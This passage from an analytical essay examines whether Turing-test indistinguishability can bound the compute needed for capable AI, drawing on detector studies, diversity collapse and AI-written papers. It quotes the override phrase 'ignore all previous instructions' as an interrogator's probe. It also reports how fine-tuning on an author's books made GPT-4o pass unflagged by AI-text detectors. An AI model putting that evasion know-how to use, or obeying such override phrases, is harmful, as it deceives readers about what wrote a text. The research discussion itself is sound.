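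Pagan and colleagues also found that the replies hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. A classifier given only the reply can miss this, but a person following the conversation might notice that the reply doesn't fit. Escaping detection this way is not good evidence of the competence that Barnett and Besiroglu infer from indistinguishability.

### What this does to the slowdown factor

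Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram usually judged text from base models to be human, but not text from their instruction-tuned versions. A detector can be trained to recognize base-model text, however. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes one trained on the output of eight versions of a model, including the base version. It was right about the base version 97% of the time, though this was its lowest score.

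These results cast doubt on the low slowdown factors calculated from assistants, such as 3 for GPTZero and 33 for Russell's experts. Those calculations assumed that an assistant's text carries only as much evidence as the base model's D implies. If the articles the experts read carried three times as much, their slowdown factor would be about 100, and the compute needed for a scientific paper would fall from 4 × 10^32 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The current ceiling would then be too high, which is safer than being too low.

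### Narrower output

Post-training usually makes a model's output less varied, which can give it away even if each text is convincing. Suppose people write 20 kinds of story equally often, and a model writes only one of them, perfectly. A judge who knows this can be 95% confident that a story of that kind is the model's, because the model writes that kind 20 times as often as people do. The formula assumes that evidence grows with every token, but this evidence comes from the choice of story and doesn't grow that way. A reader who hasn't seen the model's other stories can't use it, but Russell's expert who noticed the recurring names Emily and Sarah had the necessary experience.

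*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks this narrowing through the training of the open Olmo 3 models, using 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The two finished assistants kept 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning. Models that skipped the usual first two stages of post-training and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%, so the effect depends on the kind of post-training. When the prompt asked for a story, the base model's 16 answers contained about seven distinct stories, and the assistants' contained fewer than three. An AI judge still preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time.

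Scale can make the narrowing worse. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Llama and Qwen models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants wrote less varied ones. Asking for variety helped but did not close the gap. More compute may therefore make this clue stronger for assistants, the opposite of what the scaling law suggests. The problem may be avoidable, because their training method closed about 85% of the gap for a model with 2.5 billion parameters.

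The findings depend on what researchers count as variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in wording held steady or increased while variety in meaning fell, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites another study that found a similar pattern. But *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared AI news text with *New York Times* articles and found that newer instruction-tuned models used a narrower vocabulary than older base models.

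*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses the measurement closest to the scaling law's own, a model's loss on human responses. It tests how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Post-training raised this loss in almost every comparison. The effect was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. If the same holds for ordinary writing, the scaling law will become a worse guide to assistants with each generation.

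Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this barely improved the predictions. The result is compatible with Jones and Bergen's, because their prompt described a way of writing instead. Evidently, a persona can make a model more convincing without making it much better at predicting people.

### Training a model to imitate

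Prompts leave much of an assistant's own style in place. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models wrote reviews in the style of particular people. Each model's reviews still formed a recognisable cluster, and those by GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the furthest from human writing.

Further training can have a much larger effect. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and three assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. All had the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author they were imitating. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of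 30 living authors, using that author's complete works.

The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own passages. They and 516 college-educated general readers saw one human and one AI passage, unlabeled, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios.

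| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among expert readers. Detection by software changed even more. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it flagged none of the human passages. GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. The median fine-tuning cost of $81 per author implies about three million tokens of extra training, compared with the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama. Fine-tuning therefore made GPT-4o much harder to detect while adding almost nothing to its training compute.

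The readers chose the passages they preferred and did not have to say who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show that people could not recognise the fine-tuned passages. The detectors' failure is also less conclusive than it looks, because the detectors had presumably been trained mostly on text from ordinary assistants. But Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on the kind of output it had to recognise, and found that fine-tuning tended to make instruction-tuned models harder to detect but made some base models easier to detect. Fine-tuning on an author's books clearly removes the usual marks of an assistant, though a detector trained on the new passages might find other marks.

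### Questions aimed at weak spots

Even for a base model, a live test differs from what the scaling law describes. The law predicts an average loss that weights each kind of text by how common it is, while an interrogator can spend the whole conversation on whatever the model does worst.

Suppose one message in a thousand exposes a weakness, and the model's replies to it carry 100 times as much evidence per token as its other replies. If D averages 0.129 nats, as the law predicts for Llama, a judge with S = 53 needs about 790 tokens of ordinary conversation to recognise the model, but only about 8 tokens of its reply to the revealing message. Fixing the weakness would lower the model's loss by only 0.012 nats, which is less than 1%. Even a very low D doesn't rule out such weaknesses. The average of 0.017 nats required for a scientific paper at S = 53 still allows up to 17 nats per token in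 the worst thousandth of the text.

Post-training creates some obvious weaknesses for an interrogator to test. The message "ignore all previous instructions" exploits a model's training to follow instructions. An interrogator can also invite the witness to swear. Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. One such word gives an ideal judge at least 4.6 nats of evidence that the writer is human, about twice what 90% confidence requires.

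Few interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games used these openings, so clever questioning probably explains little of the average results so far. It could matter a lot with trained interrogators.

### Why a detectable assistant does not refute the estimate

Barnett and Besiroglu can answer much of this well, because they offer only an upper bound and accept that a competent model can be easy to recognise. The Olmo assistants wrote stories that the AI judge preferred, but their lack of variety made them less like a human population of writers. So when interrogators catch an assistant, that is weak evidence about how much compute a model trained to imitate people would need.

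The defence that the tested model is not the one in the scaling law also weakens the favourable results. An assistant that passes with a persona prompt is no closer to the model in the scaling law than one that fails without one, so its success cannot confirm the estimate. A model trained to imitate people would also have weak spots, so the defence does not address the problem of interrogators choosing questions that expose them.

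### A fair test

A fair test would use base models, or models fine-tuned to imitate particular writers, and judge them on the kind of text they were trained on. As in Reinhart's study, the model could continue the first half of a text, and judges would see either its continuation or the real second half. The texts should be newer than the model's training data, so that it cannot have memorised them. The model should also pick each token with the probability it assigns, because its loss is calculated from those probabilities. This requires a temperature setting of 1. Researchers often use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Pagan and colleagues used 0.8, and Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6.

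Practised judges would then take Barnett and Besiroglu's word-by-word test. Their version of it requires a value for D, which depends on the uncertain loss floor. Testing two base models of different sizes would avoid that problem. The difference between their losses on the same human text equals the difference between their values of D, wherever the floor lies. If L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of tokens that judges need, then:

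S = (L₁ − L₂) / (1.76 × (1/k₁ − 1/k₂))

For the 8B and 70B Llama models, the scaling law predicts a loss difference of 0.091 nats. If judges needed 360 tokens for the smaller model and 556 for the larger, S would be 53. Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that S would be the same for different models. Adding a third model would test this.

The lengths in this formula should come from trials with human text, the kind of text on which developers measure loss. Base models sometimes fail in ways that this loss barely reflects. One of Llama 3 8B's continuations in Reinhart's study contained the name Deborah 308 times, which any judge would notice quickly. Repeating the trials with the assistant version of each model, while keeping the judges, texts and pre-training compute the same, would show how much post-training adds to detectability.

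## When the judge is not a slower ideal judge

A test with base models would give a value for the slowdown factor S. Forecasters can apply that value to other models and longer texts only if people judge like an ideal judge who needs S times as much text. Forecasters can check this with the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games, because machines can judge the same conversations that the interrogators judged.

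### Machine judges and the original interrogators

*Inverse Turing Bench* reports how 14 machine judges did on its 557 pairs of transcripts. The language models among the judges got no examples to learn from and were prompted to ignore the interrogator's messages. The table compares the three best machine judges with the people who had played the games.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
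|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | About the same | About the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The column for machines without a persona includes 61 games against ELIZA. The interrogators' 40% comes from 271 games, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 46%, so bad luck does not explain the low figure.

The researchers caution that the best language-model judges came out after the models they were judging, so they may have seen similar output in training. The transcripts also cover only three language models and one persona. Interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and sometimes tried to expose it, so these chats may contain more clues than ordinary ones. These cautions limit how far the scores apply to detecting other models, but they matter less for testing the idea that a real judge is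 a slower ideal judge, because that test only requires that some judge found the evidence in the same text.

### Two kinds of slow judge

Barnett and Besiroglu described a slow judge in two ways, as someone who reacts too weakly to the evidence or as someone who notices only part of it. The argument below about how each would do in these games and the calculations in this section are new.

A judge who reacts too weakly to the evidence still makes the same choice as the ideal judge in every game, however large S is. If the transcripts favour witness A by odds of 20 to 1 and S = 53, this judge is only 51% confident in A but has to choose a witness, and so chooses A. No judge can beat the ideal one, so the ideal judge must be right at least as often as GPTZero. Interrogators who reacted this way would therefore have been right in at least 89% of games, but the real ones were right in 55%.

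A judge who notices only a random part of the evidence does worse than the ideal judge. This fits the games without a persona fairly well. GPTZero was right about 93% of the time against language models, and someone who noticed about a ninth of the evidence implied by that score would be right about 69% of the time. But overlooking evidence cannot push accuracy below 50%, so it cannot explain the 40% accuracy.

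Giving each judge a single S is also a problem, because how slow a judge is depends on what it is reading. With a single S per judge, the judge with the lowest S should do best against every witness. But Claude Opus 4.6 recognised ELIZA every time while GPTZero recognised it 59% of the time, and GPTZero did better than Claude against models with the persona.

### How much the conversations differed

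GPTZero's accuracy puts a minimum on how much difference there was to detect between the human and AI text. This limits how far a defender of the formula could explain people's poor results by saying there was little to find.

Imagine that the two witnesses in a pair swap places. A judge who is right with probability p names witness A with probability p when A is the human, and with probability 1 − p when A is the machine. The verdict depends only on the text, and processing a text cannot add information to it. The two arrangements of the text must therefore differ at least as much as the two sets of verdicts do. If the conversations are independent, this means:

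KL(human, machine) + KL(machine, human) ≥ (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

The left side, called the symmetrised divergence, is the average evidence in the human's half of the conversation plus the average evidence in the machine's. Accuracy of 89% requires at least 1.68 nats, or about 1.4 after allowing for sampling error. The interrogators' 55% requires only 0.02 nats. So the human and machine text did differ, and the interrogators failed to use most of the difference.

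The bound is much weaker evidence on whether the scaling law gives the right D. If each witness wrote about 50 tokens, 1.68 nats averages 0.017 nats per token. The Hoffmann law predicts 0.129 for Llama, but a much smaller value would also have satisfied the bound.

The formula gives a minimum of 0.08 nats for the persona games alone, where the interrogators were right 40% of the time. Being wrong that often also takes information, because anyone who knew about the pattern could reverse their verdicts and be right 60% of the time.

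### Mistaken ideas about how people write

Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with an internal model of how humans behave, and perhaps with another of how AI behaves. An interrogator can then pick a machine over a real person because the machine fits their model of humans better or their model of AI less well. Jones and Bergen expect the results of Turing tests to change quickly as people's ideas about machines change.

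An interrogator who misreads even one clue can score below 50%. The persona prompt included instructions to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and never end a sentence with a full stop. Suppose 60% of the machine's conversations contain slang and 40% of the human ones do. An interrogator who believes that only people use slang picks as human whichever witness uses it, and guesses if both or neither do. That interrogator is right 40% of the time. Someone who knows the true percentages picks the other witness and is right 60% of the time from the same evidence. The formula could describe the first interrogator only with a negative S.

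Prolific workers' accuracy against Llama with the persona rose from 35% to 44% in the longer games. A judge with a mistaken idea should become less accurate with more text, and if the misleading evidence had built up steadily, accuracy would have fallen to about 27%. Chance would not often produce a gap as large as the one between 27% and 44%. The mistaken idea may work more like a first impression, which later messages partly correct.

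Machine judges can also use mistaken criteria. GPT-3.5 was right in only 40% of the 557 pairs. Even Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 lost more than 35 points of accuracy when the witness had a persona, a larger drop than the interrogators'. *Inverse Turing Bench* suggests that a persona misleads judges that read for meaning more easily than detectors that rely on statistical patterns, and that combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone.

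### Old clues and new models

Zhao and colleagues traced judges' mistakes to particular clues. They collected answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and kept only the correct ones so that judges could not rely on errors. Each of 3,824 people read one story with a human answer and an AI answer. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged their own generation's answers.

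The table gives each group's sensitivity. Zero means guessing, and a negative value means that the judge was systematically wrong.

| Judge and AI answers | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

The two tasks are logically the same, because finding one answer also identifies the other. An ideal judge, slowed down or not, would do equally well at both. People were better at finding the AI, especially with GPT-5's answers, where they were right roughly 65% of the time (0.77) when asked to find the AI and roughly 55% (0.27) when asked to find the human. GPT-4 did better than chance at finding the AI but worse than chance at finding the human. Its own answers were longer than people's, and it correctly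 treated length as a sign of AI when asked to find the AI, but treated it as a sign of a human when asked to find the human.

Length had also been the best clue for people judging GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, but denser punctuation and fewer typing mistakes distinguished them from human answers. People made little use of these clues and kept relying on length. But frequent chatbot users had adjusted, at least when the task was to find the AI.

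The results also allow a rough check on whether S stayed constant. The statistical classifier was 98.3% accurate for GPT-4 and 92.5% accurate for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers contained about half as much evidence. If S were constant, the evidence that people used should also have halved. Their sensitivity implies that this evidence fell by a factor of about 3 when they looked for the AI and about 17 when they looked for the human, so S rose between the two models. The size of the rise is very uncertain, because 98.3% is close to 100% and the classifier's 12 text features cannot capture everything an ideal judge would see.

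### Weak evidence and strong evidence

A constant S also assumes that people discount all evidence by the same factor. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence. Participants had to judge which of two states was true from a signal of known reliability. They overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. If x is the strength of a signal in nats, people on average treated it as:

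perceived strength = 0.88 × x^0.76

A signal that should make someone 90% sure therefore makes them about 83% sure, which corresponds to an S of 1.4. People treat a signal of 0.129 nats, Llama's predicted average per token, as about 0.19 nats, which corresponds to an S below 1. Both values are far below 53. People do not discount evidence that heavily when they know how strong it is, so a large S must come mostly from evidence they overlook or misread.

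If an experiment reveals a text in small pieces, readers who overreact to each piece may feel 90% confident too early. But Augenblick and colleagues found that people give too little weight to the number of signals, which would make readers slower to reach that confidence. Experimenters would have to measure which effect is stronger.

### The experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed

The word-by-word test that Barnett and Besiroglu outlined would measure S directly. Experimenters would divide the average number of words that practised volunteers need to become 90% confident by the number an ideal judge would need, calculated from the KL divergences. The test would also check the prediction that S is the same for different distributions of text.

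The estimate of 4 × 10^32 FLOP for a whole scientific paper, about ten million times GPT-4o's compute, assumes that S is constant. If differences instead become harder to notice as they become subtler, so that S doubles each time D falls to a quarter, then about 50,000 times GPT-4o's compute, or 2 × 10^30 FLOP, would be enough. The original estimate would still be a valid upper bound, but it would be about 200 times higher than necessary.

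As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of this experiment.

### The nearest thing so far

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) came closest, with a game called RoFT. Students on an artificial intelligence course read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Every passage began with human writing, and about nine in ten switched to text from a language model at some point. After each sentence, players either continued or declared that a machine had written it, which ended the round. They scored five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

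Over 21,646 rounds, players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They scored an average of 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 for random play. In some control rounds the passage switched to an unrelated news article, which should have been obvious, but the average score was still only 2.75. Inattention therefore probably explains many of the misses.

Scores rose with practice in only one of the two classes. Students in that class earned course credit according to their points and had a detailed guide to the errors that models make. The other class received credit for playing, regardless of score, and did not improve. Players who cited a lapse of common sense as their reason scored highest, and those who cited bad grammar scored lowest.

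RoFT also provides evidence on whether a lower loss makes a model harder to detect. Stories by the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, were harder to spot than those by the smallest, with 117 million, as the scaling law predicts. The two models' losses differ by about 0.43 nats per token, according to the Hoffmann formula. Dugan and colleagues also fine-tuned the large version on recipes, which lowered its loss on them by 0.63 nats per token. To their surprise, the fine-tuned model's recipes were no harder to spot, even though this was the larger improvement in loss. The comparison isn't perfect, because it involves two kinds of text and the models wrote with settings that favour likely words.

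In a later round, researchers compared GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to the large GPT-2 and found no significant difference from about 2,000 judgements in each of three genres. They attribute this to the format, in which players see only one sentence at a time, and think that comparing the best models this way could require orders of magnitude more data.

RoFT does not give a value for S. Players never had to reach 90% confidence, and the scoring penalized an early accusation more than a late one. They also knew that each passage began with human-written text, which no judge in the Direct Approach knows.

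Stronger evidence against a constant S comes from changing how a model picks its words. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared three methods of choosing each next token. Methods that made text more convincing to people also left statistical irregularities that made it easier for software to detect. If an ideal judge therefore needs less text and a human needs more, S goes up even though the model is the same. Changing the method changes the distribution of the text, so this conflicts with the prediction that S is the same for different distributions.

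### Why letting judges stop is difficult

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) tried something very close to the proposed experiment in *Spot The Bot* and gave it up. Paid annotators opened a conversation turn by turn until they were ready to say which speakers were bots. Each extra turn lowered their score, and the winner on a leaderboard received a bonus. Some annotators always decided after a single exchange, which amounted to guessing, while others opened the whole conversation first. The researchers concluded that the method needed too much adjustment to be reliable.

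They switched to showing different people the first two, three or five exchanges of each conversation. They then estimated how long each bot lasted before people spotted it, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. In everyday conversations, annotators judged a GPT-2-based bot to be human 30% of the time after two exchanges, 34% after three and 22% after five. This design measures how detection changes with conversation length without relying on anyone's decision to stop.

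Another approach is to ask judges afterwards what they noticed. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), 20 participants each reviewed 40 pairs of dialogues and marked the message that revealed which one was simulated. Their answers show where the clue was, but not how much text a reader needs to decide, because participants could already see the later messages.

### How to run it today

Volunteers would first need practice with feedback, to remove mistaken ideas like those that fooled the interrogators. Milička and colleagues found large gains after only 17 pairs of texts. Training should continue until accuracy levels off, which may take much longer. It would also help to ask volunteers for their reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that people's explanations were a moderately good match for the clues they had used, so a trainer could often see which idea was wrong.

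To avoid the problem Deriu's team had, the experimenters could stop letting volunteers choose when to stop reading. The text would appear in steps of perhaps 25 words, and after each step the volunteer would state a probability that a human wrote it. At the end, the software would choose one step at random and pay the volunteer based on the answer given there. Volunteers would then gain nothing by rushing or by waiting for the whole text.

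The payment rule has to be easy to understand. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two tokens came from a real text rather than a small GPT-2. Participants chose among 11 probabilities and earned points under a weighted logarithmic rule, which some found hard to follow. Their probabilities were less accurate than those of the small GPT-2. Experimenters should therefore not assume that a stated 90% is accurate. They can check how often such answers are right and find the text length at which volunteers are right 90% of the time.

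Nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing, so the ideal judge needs a stand-in. One option is to calculate how probable each text is under the tested base model and under a much stronger one. On human text, the average difference between the two log probabilities equals the difference between the models' losses, which cannot be larger than the tested model's D. Another option is a detector trained on unfinished texts. *SPADE* (2025) tested such detectors on chats and found that they became more accurate as more of the user's messages arrived. Any stand-in needs more text than the ideal judge, so using one underestimates S. A compute ceiling based on that estimate would be too high, which is safer than too low.

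Testing whether S is constant requires several kinds of text, which should include at least the output of three base models of different sizes, each writing both with its full range of words and with unlikely words removed. If volunteers were right 75% of the time on one kind of text, and S were twice as large for another kind with the same D, they would be right about 68% of the time on the second kind at the same length. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about 700 judgements for each kind of text, or more if volunteers differ a lot in skill.

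An easier first step would use the transcripts that Jones and Bergen have published. Trained readers could see the two witnesses' messages a few at a time, in games where the machine had the persona. If feedback raised their accuracy from 40% to well above 50%, mistaken ideas were the interrogators' main problem, and measuring an S for trained judges would make sense. If their accuracy stayed near 50%, they would be missing evidence that GPTZero can find in the same few messages.

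## What short conversations say about long work

A measured value of S would show how much text a judge needs to recognise a model. The Direct Approach then has to get from there to a claim about what the model can do. Barnett and Besiroglu's argument has three steps:

1. A trained judge needs more text than a typical piece of work contains to tell the model from a human expert doing the same work.
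2. A model this hard to recognise does the work at least as well as the expert.
3. A model that does the work at least as well can replace the expert.

Witnesses in the fifteen-minute games run by Jones and Bergen probably wrote about 95 tokens each, while a typical scientific paper has about 5,600. Passing such a game supports the argument only if a hundred tokens of chat can stand in for thousands of tokens of research.

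### Extrapolating from a hundred tokens

If evidence builds up steadily, a short test can be used to estimate how well judges would do on a long text. Interrogators were right in 44% of the fifteen-minute games against Llama with a persona, and the 95% interval ends just above 52%. Even at 52%, the accuracy formula implies that a judge would need about 50,000 tokens, or nine papers, to recognise Llama. (This and the other conversions in this section are new calculations.) Yet Russell's expert readers needed only about 465 tokens to recognise articles by models with similar training compute. Those experts were much better judges, and the articles had no persona to disguise them, but nobody could have predicted the 465-token figure from the chat results.

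Some faults also appear only in long texts. If a model wrote every stretch of 100 tokens exactly as a scientist would but had no access to anything earlier, no judge could detect it from a 100-token sample. In a whole paper, however, the method would not fit the question and the conclusion would not fit the results. Real models use far more than 100 tokens of context, but Scheibner and colleagues found that models learn long-range structure most slowly.

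### What small talk can show

Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, or about 120 games spread over six machine witnesses. Most of the others involved small talk, which requires little skill from either witness. An interrogator might be unable to tell a surgeon from a bus driver after chatting with each for five minutes about the weather and their weekend, but that wouldn't show that the driver can perform surgery.

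Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. When Turing wrote, a lack of intelligence was most likely to give a machine away. Now greater competence can make a machine easier to identify, because showing too much knowledge can also give it away. A model may therefore have to feign ignorance to be judged human.

The researchers don't think the models won by simple tricks alone, because to win, a model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. They also think models could already take over the parts of jobs that consist of brief exchanges, without the other party noticing. So the indistinguishability argument may hold for short conversations, since a model that passes as human in them can handle the ones that some jobs require.

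Barnett and Besiroglu's method calls for an expert judge, tools if needed, and the expert's own task. The chat tests had none of these, which gives Barnett and Besiroglu a good reply to anyone who cites the tests against them. But if small talk cannot refute the step from indistinguishability to competence, success at small talk cannot support it either.

Even an expert who reads a whole paper sees only a report of the research. Invented results can read just like real ones, so a model might write a convincing report without being able to do the experiment. A judge who can rerun the code or inspect the raw data can catch much of this imitation, so the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence is far more plausible for that judge than for one who only reads.

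### AI-written papers in peer review

The closest evidence for paper-length work comes from peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system built on existing language models. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and writes up the result. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as a kind of "AI Scientist Turing Test".

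The researchers picked the three papers from a larger output. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the paper described, and that the formatting was right, but they changed nothing in the papers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) lists the other two, on mislabelled training data and on pest detection, as rejected.

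The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each AI paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least two of the three would be rejected 22% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, at least one would be accepted 27% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with papers as good as the workshop's average submission and with much worse ones. Yamada's team also reviewed the papers and thought that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. In the *Nature* version of the study, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this peer-review process had "a lower bar".

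Review scores also measure merit rather than indistinguishability. A reviewer can recommend a paper that obviously came from a machine, or reject one that seems human. The scores are noisy, too. Yamada and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which two separate sets of reviewers judged the same submissions. One set rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

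Reviewers who had worked on the subject themselves were harsher. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents wrote two full papers, and researchers who had written the original human papers reviewed them in depth. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers complained of poorly motivated experiments, no new contribution and impenetrable writing. They presumably knew that agents had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. People surveyed about the project had given a median 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

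A newer system did much better, but its reviewers were automated. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 107 research problems from recent publications. The agent beat the best human result on 86 of them and wrote a paper about each success. Two automated reviewers rated these papers above the average for accepted papers at recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences.

These ratings are hard to interpret, because AI reviewers may favour AI writing. Liu and colleagues had people and AI models score the same physics proposals. The AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about one point out of five higher than human ones, while people scored both about equally. The checks on ScientistTwo's work are more convincing than its ratings. Nam's team reran the released code to confirm the reported numbers, and checked all 1,814 references and found none invented. These checks are closer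 than ordinary peer review to Barnett and Besiroglu's judge with tools.

### A Turing test between machines

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success at imitation correlates with general ability. In its version of the test, model A passes against model B if B cannot reliably distinguish A imitating B from another copy of B. B is both the judge and the target of imitation, as people are in Turing's game. In each trial, B questions one partner, which is equally likely to be A or a copy of B.

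The 2,160 trials involved nine language models. A model's overall score is the average of how often it convinced the other models and how often it was right as the judge. The last column shows its rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many standard benchmarks.

| Model | Convinced the judge | Right as judge | Overall score | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
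| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% | 0.471 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 0.445 | 9 |

The overall scores put the models in almost the same order as the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This supports a link between performance in imitation games and competence. But the Direct Approach relies only on the ability to convince a judge, and the rank correlation for that ability alone is 0.73. DeepSeek V3.2 was the second most convincing imitator but ranked sixth on the benchmarks. With nine models, neither correlation is precise.

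The researchers also checked whether model A passes as model C when A passes as B and B passes as C. It should if passing as another model meant being at least as competent. At the strictest threshold, this held in just under 60% of cases. Sampling error probably explains some of the failures, since a single lucky trial can change the result for a borderline pair.

Their experiments with conversation length bear most directly on short tests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. If evidence had built up steadily, 90% after three turns would imply about 77% after one. A one-turn test would have passed an imitator that two more turns exposed. Extra turns did not help a weak judge, Ministral 8B, which rarely caught Gemini however long they talked. The researchers varied the length for only five pairs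 of models.

The machine judges asked harder questions than people do. About 63% of the conversations analysed included a substantive question about science, mathematics, logic, coding or facts. Mitropolsky and colleagues reported logic or mathematics questions in 3% of human Turing-test conversations, and other general-knowledge questions in under 6%. The machine judges also looked for one another's verbal habits in 88.5% of conversations. Most results stayed about the same when the instructions banned clues about identity and style, so those habits do not fully explain the results.

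Familiarity mattered as well as ability. When Gemini could question a copy of Claude Opus before the test, its imitation went from clearly recognisable to practically indistinguishable, although Gemini had not changed. In the paper's extreme example, B asks for a password that every copy of B has, so a model could be better than B at everything else and still fail.

### Competence that people can recognise

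Liu and colleagues' proposals are a real, if small, example of AI work that is competent but distinguishable from human work. Human reviewers recognised most of the AI-written plans but rated them 3.51 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.52 for the human-written ones. They rated DeepSeek's plans highest, at 3.74, and still identified 81% of them as AI-written. The plans covered only eight projects.

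Peer reviews are another kind of expert writing in which AI has done well. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of articles with reviews by well-paid human experts, chosen because journal editors and authors had judged them unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Of two earlier comparisons they cite, one favoured human reviewers and the other favoured AI.

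The most dramatic example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

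Alpöge did not publish the written version, which he called unreadable "slop". He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. A judge could rule out a human author from the page count alone.

Ordinary AI prose was also still easy to recognise in late 2026, at least for other models. Desai and colleagues found that the clues go beyond wording. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories. Post-training may explain much of this, but even so, models had become extremely capable while remaining easy to recognise.

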